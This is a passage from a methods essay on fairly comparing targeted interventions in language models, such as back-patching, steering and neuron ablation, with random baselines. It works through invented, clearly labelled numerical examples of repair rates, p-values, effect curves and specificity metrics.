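Suppose a researcher tries 20 interventions on the diagnosed component and reports the best, then tries one intervention on each of 19 random components. If all 39 attempts are equally good on average, the diagnosed component gets the top score with probability 20/39, or 51%. Ranking first among the 20 components would give a p-value of .05, even though a worthless diagnosis would produce that result about half the time. With 496 attempts on the diagnosed component instead of 20, the probability is 496/515, or 96%.

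As with the ten doubled neurons, each random component therefore needs the same 20 attempts. These attempts repeat the search for a repair, but not the process of choosing which component to repair. If the researcher picked the component because a probe was accurate there, the random components shouldn't have to pass the same probe test, since the experiment measures the value of choosing that way. But if the researcher picked it because intervening there worked best among 30 components, each random draw needs its own pool of 30 components, from which the one that responds best to intervention is selected.

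*What Would Falsify It?* avoids comparing layers by their results. Without intervening, it selects the layer where a hint in the prompt is easiest to read from the activations. The paper warns that choosing a layer by an intervention's effect would bias the test that follows, but also that the model may not use the hint at the layer where it is readable. A search based on outcomes may therefore find a better layer for the intervention.

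For back-patching, the random arm could insert vectors from other questions at the same 496 pairs of layers. Another baseline could reverse the patch by copying an earlier vector into a later layer. There are also 496 such pairs in a 32-layer model, but this patch makes the model skip layers instead of repeating them. If skipping layers repaired as many answers as repeating them, extra computation would be unlikely to explain the repairs.

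Matching the number of tests is a good start. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), which intervenes on sparse-autoencoder features while a model answers multiple-choice questions, tests the same number of features for each of the two selection methods it compares. It also repeats a random selection of 100 active features ten times, which is too few for a strict rank test but gives some idea of the spread.

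### Recording and reporting attempts

To make these comparisons, researchers need a record of every attempt, including the question, component, strength, random seed and answer. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies every saved state from a model's written reasoning, at three late layers, into a run where the model has to answer at once, and labels each state by whether the right answer appears. It includes questions where the written reasoning ended in a wrong answer. Researchers can use such labels to calculate the success rate per attempt as well as per question.

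The following invented results come from back-patching a 32-layer model on 100 wrong answers, with another 100 wrong answers used for tuning. Each of 19 random arms repeats the same search but uses vectors from other questions.

| What the researcher reports | Back-patching | Average random arm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 49,600 attempts that gave a right answer | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Questions repaired by at least one pair | 40 | 36 |
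| Questions repaired by the best pair, chosen on these questions | 12 | 10 |
| Questions repaired by one pair, chosen on the tuning questions | 7 | 5 |

If the paper reported only the 40, back-patching would look like an effective repair and strong confirmation of the diagnosis. A user could expect the repair rate in the last row, 7 in 100, and the targeting advantage is two questions. The success rate per attempt shows how rarely an arbitrary patch works. Running the same patches on right answers would show how often they do harm.

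Choosing the pair on separate questions works only because the same pair can be reused. Dufour and colleagues prove that if a random perturbation is drawn afresh for each question, a good score on the tuning questions gives no information about the test questions, so selection can't help. The researcher should save the chosen layers, directions or random seeds and apply them unchanged to the test questions.

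For factual questions, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses a version of Causal Tracing to select layers on one set of cases, then tests those layers as fixed hypotheses on another set.

Without separate data for choosing the component, the researcher has to correct for the whole search. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic after someone scans many components and picks the best. Its simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of components. For the 144 places in the professor experiment, the threshold would fall from .05 to about .00035, and a rank p-value would need at least 2,879 random draws to reach it. Testing one place chosen on separate cases needs only 19 draws to reach .05.

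Repeating the search can still take a lot of computation. For LLaMA 3 8B, Biran and colleagues had 371 wrong answers. Using 100 of them to choose among 496 pairs and the other 271 for testing would take 49,871 runs per arm, or almost a million for one targeted and 19 random arms. If each arm instead tried the same 25 pairs, drawn at random in advance, the total would be 55,420. The shorter search might leave out the best pair, but it would do so for every arm. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) examines whether a guided search, which chooses each new candidate from the scores of earlier ones, could reduce the computation needed for weight perturbations. If the targeted arm uses such a search, each random arm has to run its own from scratch, because the targeted arm's scores would guide it to the wrong candidates.

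## Metrics that separate targeting from strength, worked on one example

Even a fair comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion if researchers report only one number. In this invented example, a researcher collects 200 questions that a model answers wrongly and 200 that it answers correctly, then runs a targeted repair on all 400. The repair fixes 60 of the wrong answers and breaks 10 of the right ones. The researcher also runs 20 random repairs with the same budget. On average, they fix 38 answers and break 12, and the best fixes 47.

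### Fixes, breaks and the targeting advantage

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain of the targeted repair | 60 − 10 | 50 answers |
| Average net gain of the random repairs | 38 − 12 | 26 answers |
| Targeting advantage in fixes | 60 − 38 | 22 answers |
| Targeting advantage in net gain | 50 − 26 | 24 answers |
| Share of the raw effect that the random arm reproduces | 38/60 | 63% |
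| Rank p-value | (1 + 0)/(20 + 1) | 1/21, or .048 |

A paper without the random arm would report 60 fixes, but an arbitrary repair of the same size achieves almost two-thirds as many. The evidence for the diagnosis is the 22 additional fixes. The p-value would still be 1/21 if the repair had fixed only 48 answers, an advantage of 10.

The 63% doesn't mean that the random repairs fix the same questions as the targeted one. For each of the 60 questions the targeted repair fixes, the researcher can count how many random repairs also fix it. Suppose nearly all the random repairs fix the same 25 questions, and none fixes another 20. The model was probably already close to answering the 25 correctly, so any disturbance could fix them. The 20 are therefore the best place to look for an effect specific to the targeted repair.

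Net gain also depends on the model's original accuracy, which is rarely exactly 50%. The targeted repair fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the repair will fix 30 answers and break 45. It helps only if the model's accuracy is below 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. At 90% accuracy, the random repairs would do even worse, with 19 fixes and 54 breaks. The targeted repair's net gain would still be 20 answers higher than theirs, so the results can support a diagnosis even when the repair isn't worth using.

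### When the targeted repair is the best of 30 settings

Now suppose the 60 fixes came from the best of 30 settings, while each random repair was tested at only one. The researcher has to rebuild the random distribution by running all 30 settings on each of the 20 random sets and keeping the best result from each set. If a set's results are normally distributed around 38 with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 30 will be about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, or about 48 fixes.

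| | One setting per random set | Best of 30 per random set |
|---|---|---|
| Average fixes | 38 | 48 |
| Fixes by the best random set | 47 | 61 |
| Targeting advantage | 22 | 12 |
| Share reproduced | 63% | 80% |
| Rank p-value | 1/21, or .048 | 2/21, or .095 |

Ranking the targeted repair among all 600 random results would be a mistake, because it compares the best of 30 targeted attempts with single random attempts. If only one random result reached 60, this ranking would give a misleading p-value of 2/601, or .003.

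Both arms also need the same selection rule. The setting with the most fixes is often the strongest, so it may also break more right answers. If the researcher chose the targeted setting by net gain, choosing the random settings by fixes alone would give the random arm a lower net gain than it could have reached.

### Effect curves

An effect curve shows an intervention's result over a range of strengths. Suppose the researcher returns to one setting per arm and varies only its strength, with the original comparison at strength 1.

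| Strength | Targeted: fixes | Targeted: breaks | Random: fixes | Random: breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 38 | 12 |
| 2 | 66 | 31 | 55 | 33 |
| 4 | 41 | 88 | 49 | 80 |

At strength 1, the targeted repair fixes 22 more answers than the random repairs. At strength 4, it fixes 8 fewer, because it pushes the model past the right answer or damages its output. Someone who tested only strength 4 would reject a diagnosis that results at lower strength support. *SteerCheck* warns that matching interventions at one level of KL doesn't show how they would compare at another.

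Real curves also level off. The LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* describes experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The experiments copied differences in neuron activations from a prompt about San Francisco's state to one about Dallas's, to change the model's answer for the capital from Austin to Sacramento. The effect grew smoothly between strengths of 0.25 and 1, then stopped growing or fell slightly.

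The horizontal axis can also be the number of components. For the Lion King question, Yavuz plotted the effect of every subset of the 12 selected neurons against the subset's size. The effect grew gradually as neurons were added, but it varied considerably among subsets of the same size. A point on such a curve therefore depends on which neurons the researcher chose as well as how many.

### Comparing at equal side effects

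The curves also let us compare repairs that break the same number of right answers. The targeted repair breaks 10 at strength 1. The random repairs break 10 at strength 0.875, where linear interpolation between strengths 0.5 and 1 gives 32 fixes. The targeted repair therefore makes 28 more fixes than the random repairs when both break 10 answers, compared with 22 more at equal strength.

The adjustment can also remove most of an advantage. Suppose the targeted repair had broken 33 correct answers at strength 1 instead of 10. The random repairs also break 33 at strength 2, where they fix 55, so the targeted repair's advantage would fall from 22 fixes to 5. Most of the apparent benefit of targeting would have come from a stronger intervention.

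Researchers should choose these strengths on tuning questions, separately for each random repair, since some do more harm than others at the same setting.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used a related rule to compare three ways of steering models towards honesty or compassion. For each method, it chose the layer, strength and token positions that most increased the desired trait while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. This limits the side effects but doesn't make them equal, because one method may be just above the 90% threshold and another far above it.

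The rule also covers only the side effect it measures, which here was coherence, defined as fluency, structure and grammar. Adding the same vector to every token damaged general abilities more than steering only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary, and it made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. A factual repair should therefore have limits on broken answers and off-target KL as well as on fluency loss.

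### Specificity ratios

A specificity ratio is the targeted effect divided by the random effect. In the invented example it is 60/38, or about 1.6, which is just the reciprocal of the 63%. The ratio becomes unstable when the random effect is close to zero.

*do we need sparsity afterall* reports a ratio of 221 between the effects of targeted and random patching. The targeted intervention patched 100 neurons in Gemma-2-2B to make the model begin its reply with "Well" instead of "How" and answer a question instead of repeating it. This raised the logit of "Well" relative to "How" by 11.06, while patching random neurons raised it by 0.05. The table shows how the ratio and the advantage would change if the random shift were slightly different.

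| Random shift, in logits | Specificity ratio | Targeting advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 22 | 10.56 |
| 0.05 (reported) | 221 | 11.01 |
| 0.01 | 1,106 | 11.05 |
| 0 | Undefined | 11.06 |
| −0.05 | −221 | 11.11 |

Because of rounding, a shift reported as 0.05 could be anything from 0.045 to 0.055, so the ratio could be anywhere from 201 to 246. The choice of control affects the ratio more. Patching at the wrong token position gave a shift of 0.75, which lowers the ratio to about 15 but still leaves an advantage of 10.31 logits.

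The near-zero random shift isn't surprising either. The post's author chose the neurons by multiplying each one's activation difference by its estimated influence on the same pair of logits. A commenter objected that sorting by influence should find a powerful group even among random neurons. The author replied that the ranking also requires a neuron's activation to differ between the two prompts. That makes the selected neurons more relevant to the prompts, but it also gives them a larger push than random ones would usually get. As with Yavuz's two-step questions, a stricter random arm would apply the same ranking to a random pool.

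Researchers should report the targeted effect, the random effect, and the difference between them, adding the ratio only if the random effect is clearly different from zero. The 11-logit shift is real, but it was a change in the first word of a reply, not a factual repair.

### Logit margins, multiple choice and written answers

A repair can improve the margin between two answers without making the model produce the right one, as with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.5, the correct answer "France" 0.3 and "Spain" 0.2. A repair lowers the logit of "Italy" by 3 and that of "France" by 1.

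| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50% | 7% |
| France | 30% | 33% |
| Spain | 20% | 60% |

The margin of "France" over "Italy" has risen by 2 logits, and the error would count as repaired on a multiple-choice question with only those two options, even though the model now writes "Spain".

In a similar case from Yavuz's experiments, the right answer was "Italy" and the alternative was "Leonardo", but Qwen3-1.7B answered "France" after Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero. Written answers can also be hard to score. On a question about the Beatles, patching changed the answer from "England" to "Liverpool, England". Yavuz's rule counted this as a switch to the alternative because the text began with "Liverpool", although it still contained the right answer.

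Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that steering studies should test open-ended answers, account for the model's confidence, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include a baseline. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept changes to its programming. When asked to authorise a more formal tone, the model agreed if the prompt listed the options "yes" and "no". When the prompt omitted them, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

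Confidence matters because a model can write one answer when another is about equally likely. For example, when Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-term thinking, it still wrote that it would wait for a better car. But at the decisive word, "latter" (to wait) and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so random sampling could have produced either. A repair that makes "France" only slightly more likely than "Italy" would be just as unreliable, so researchers should report the right answer's probability or sample several answers.

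Pres and colleagues also measured separately how much steering raised the likelihood of wanted text and lowered that of unwanted text. On the prompts where the original model did worst, ITI did both equally, while the short-term-thinking vector lowered the likelihood of both kinds of text. In the example above, measuring the two separately would show that the repair had pushed "France" down too. Pres and colleagues tested only 50 prompts per behaviour, though, and had no random arm.

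In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show how much measures of factual repair can differ. They edited models one fact at a time, using only questions the model had previously got wrong. The table gives success rates for Llama-3-8B, in per cent.

| Method | Usual editing test | Written answers | Written answers, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.0 | 57.6 |
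| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| ROME, corrected version | 98.7 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 56.6 |

The usual test cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. It also supplies the correct preceding words and gives credit for partial matches, as the scoring used by Datta and colleagues does. If a model gets each word of a four-word answer right 90% of the time when the earlier words are correct, it scores 90% on this test but would write the whole answer correctly only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the time.

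The usual test also leaves out anything the model writes after the answer. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory, did badly on written answers mainly because the model gave the right answer and then continued with errors. Fine-tuning ranked first on the usual test but behind ROME and MEMIT on written answers.

Researchers should therefore judge whether a repair works by the model's written answers. Logit margins are still useful for testing a diagnosis, because they can show effects too small to change any answers.

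### Rewordings and answers that should not change

A fix that disappears when someone rewords the question hasn't corrected the fact. Suppose the researcher rewords each question three ways and counts a fix only if the model answers the original and all three rewordings correctly. Of the targeted repair's 60 fixes, 36 remain, while the random repairs keep 12 of their 38 on average. The advantage grows from 22 to 24, and the share that the random repairs reproduce falls from 63% to 33%. This would be better evidence for the diagnosis than the original result, because most of the random fixes depended on the exact wording. If only 15 of the targeted fixes had remained, the advantage would have fallen to 3.

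Testing whether other facts have stayed intact requires just as much care. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 ZsRE questions that papers use for this purpose. Before any editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers agreed with the dataset's on only 33% of the questions. Even within that 33%, the model's answer matched the expected wording exactly only 0.5% of the time.

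Looser scoring has the opposite fault. When the test supplied the preceding words, the unedited model got 40.6% of the tokens right on questions where its own answer agreed with the dataset's, and 37.6% where it didn't, so the score depended very little on whether the model knew the fact. For example, a model given "Massachusetts" can guess "Institute of Technology" without knowing where someone works.

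Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how far an edit moves the model from its own earlier predictions. The simplest such measure is KL divergence, which works even if the model was originally wrong. But KL divergence measured at the end of the question can miss changes later in the answer, and it counts harmless changes of wording, so it is best reported alongside the number of broken answers. The invented example avoids the mismatch with the dataset because the researcher chose 200 questions that this model had answered correctly.

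The right answers may also survive only under easy conditions. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact. Control specificity means that behaviour closely related to the target stays intact, and robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays intact under harder conditions.

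In one experiment, they steered models to follow a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. They then tested the same models with no passage and with a distracting one that was on topic but didn't answer the question. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the range over five steering methods.

| Test | Accuracy before steering | Change, in percentage points |
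|---|---|---|
| Follows a passage that contradicts its memory | 35% | +17 to +22 |
| Answers from memory, no passage | 49% | −6 to +3 |
| Answers from memory despite a distracting passage | 46% | −21 to −25 |

The first two rows look like a precise intervention. The third suggests that steering made the model rely more on whatever text it was given. Three other models showed the same pattern. Goyal and Daumé chose the strength and position of the steering to balance the first two tests, which may help explain why the damage appeared only in the third.

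They didn't test random directions, which might have made the models just as easy to distract. In the invented example, the researcher could put a distracting passage before each of the 200 questions that the model answers correctly, then test the targeted and random repairs again. Suppose the targeted repair breaks 60 answers that the unmodified model still gets right despite the passage, while the random repairs break 20. The targeted repair would have a specific effect, but probably on how much the model relies on its prompt rather than on the facts it stores.

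### The eight cases compared

The table applies the same distinctions to the eight cases. For each case, it lists what the comparison held equal, what it left unequal, and which claim the evidence still supports.

| Case | Matched | Left unmatched | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME at other layers | Editing method, free parameters and facts | Tuning, which used layer 6; most scores were also near the maximum | ROME can write a fact at many layers, and tracing is a poor guide to the best one |
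| Truthfulness heads | Number of heads, training data and objective | Trainable parameters, which depend on how many layers the heads occupy | Probes help to choose heads for ITI, but a good trained edit doesn't need those heads |
| Hallucination neurons | Number of neurons, in some studies layer by layer | Size of each neuron's contribution and, in one study, possibly the scaling factor | The neurons help to predict false answers and influence compliance, but suppressing them hasn't repaired facts |
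| Neuron groups in factual questions | Number of neurons in each layer and type of intervention | Activation size and the search that chose the neurons | Selected neurons can change answers that random ones don't, but part of the effect doesn't depend on the content |
| Truthfulness direction | Off-target KL and the procedure for setting strength | Similarity to the tested direction, which differed between random families | The direction beats unrelated directions on average, but nearby directions do almost as well |
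| Norm and KL matching | Norm or change in output, depending on the rule | Whatever the chosen rule leaves free | The rule for matching strength can change which of two patches looks stronger |
| Fine-tuning as a baseline | Facts, models and test questions | The search over 160 locations, which only fine-tuning received | Well-implemented fine-tuning is a strong baseline, but the size of its lead is uncertain |
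| Back-patching and random perturbations | Nothing for back-patching, which had no random arm; number of voters for the perturbed models | Number of attempts for back-patching; selection in some of the voting comparisons | Some patch can often produce the right answer, and voting can produce large gains without a change to any component |
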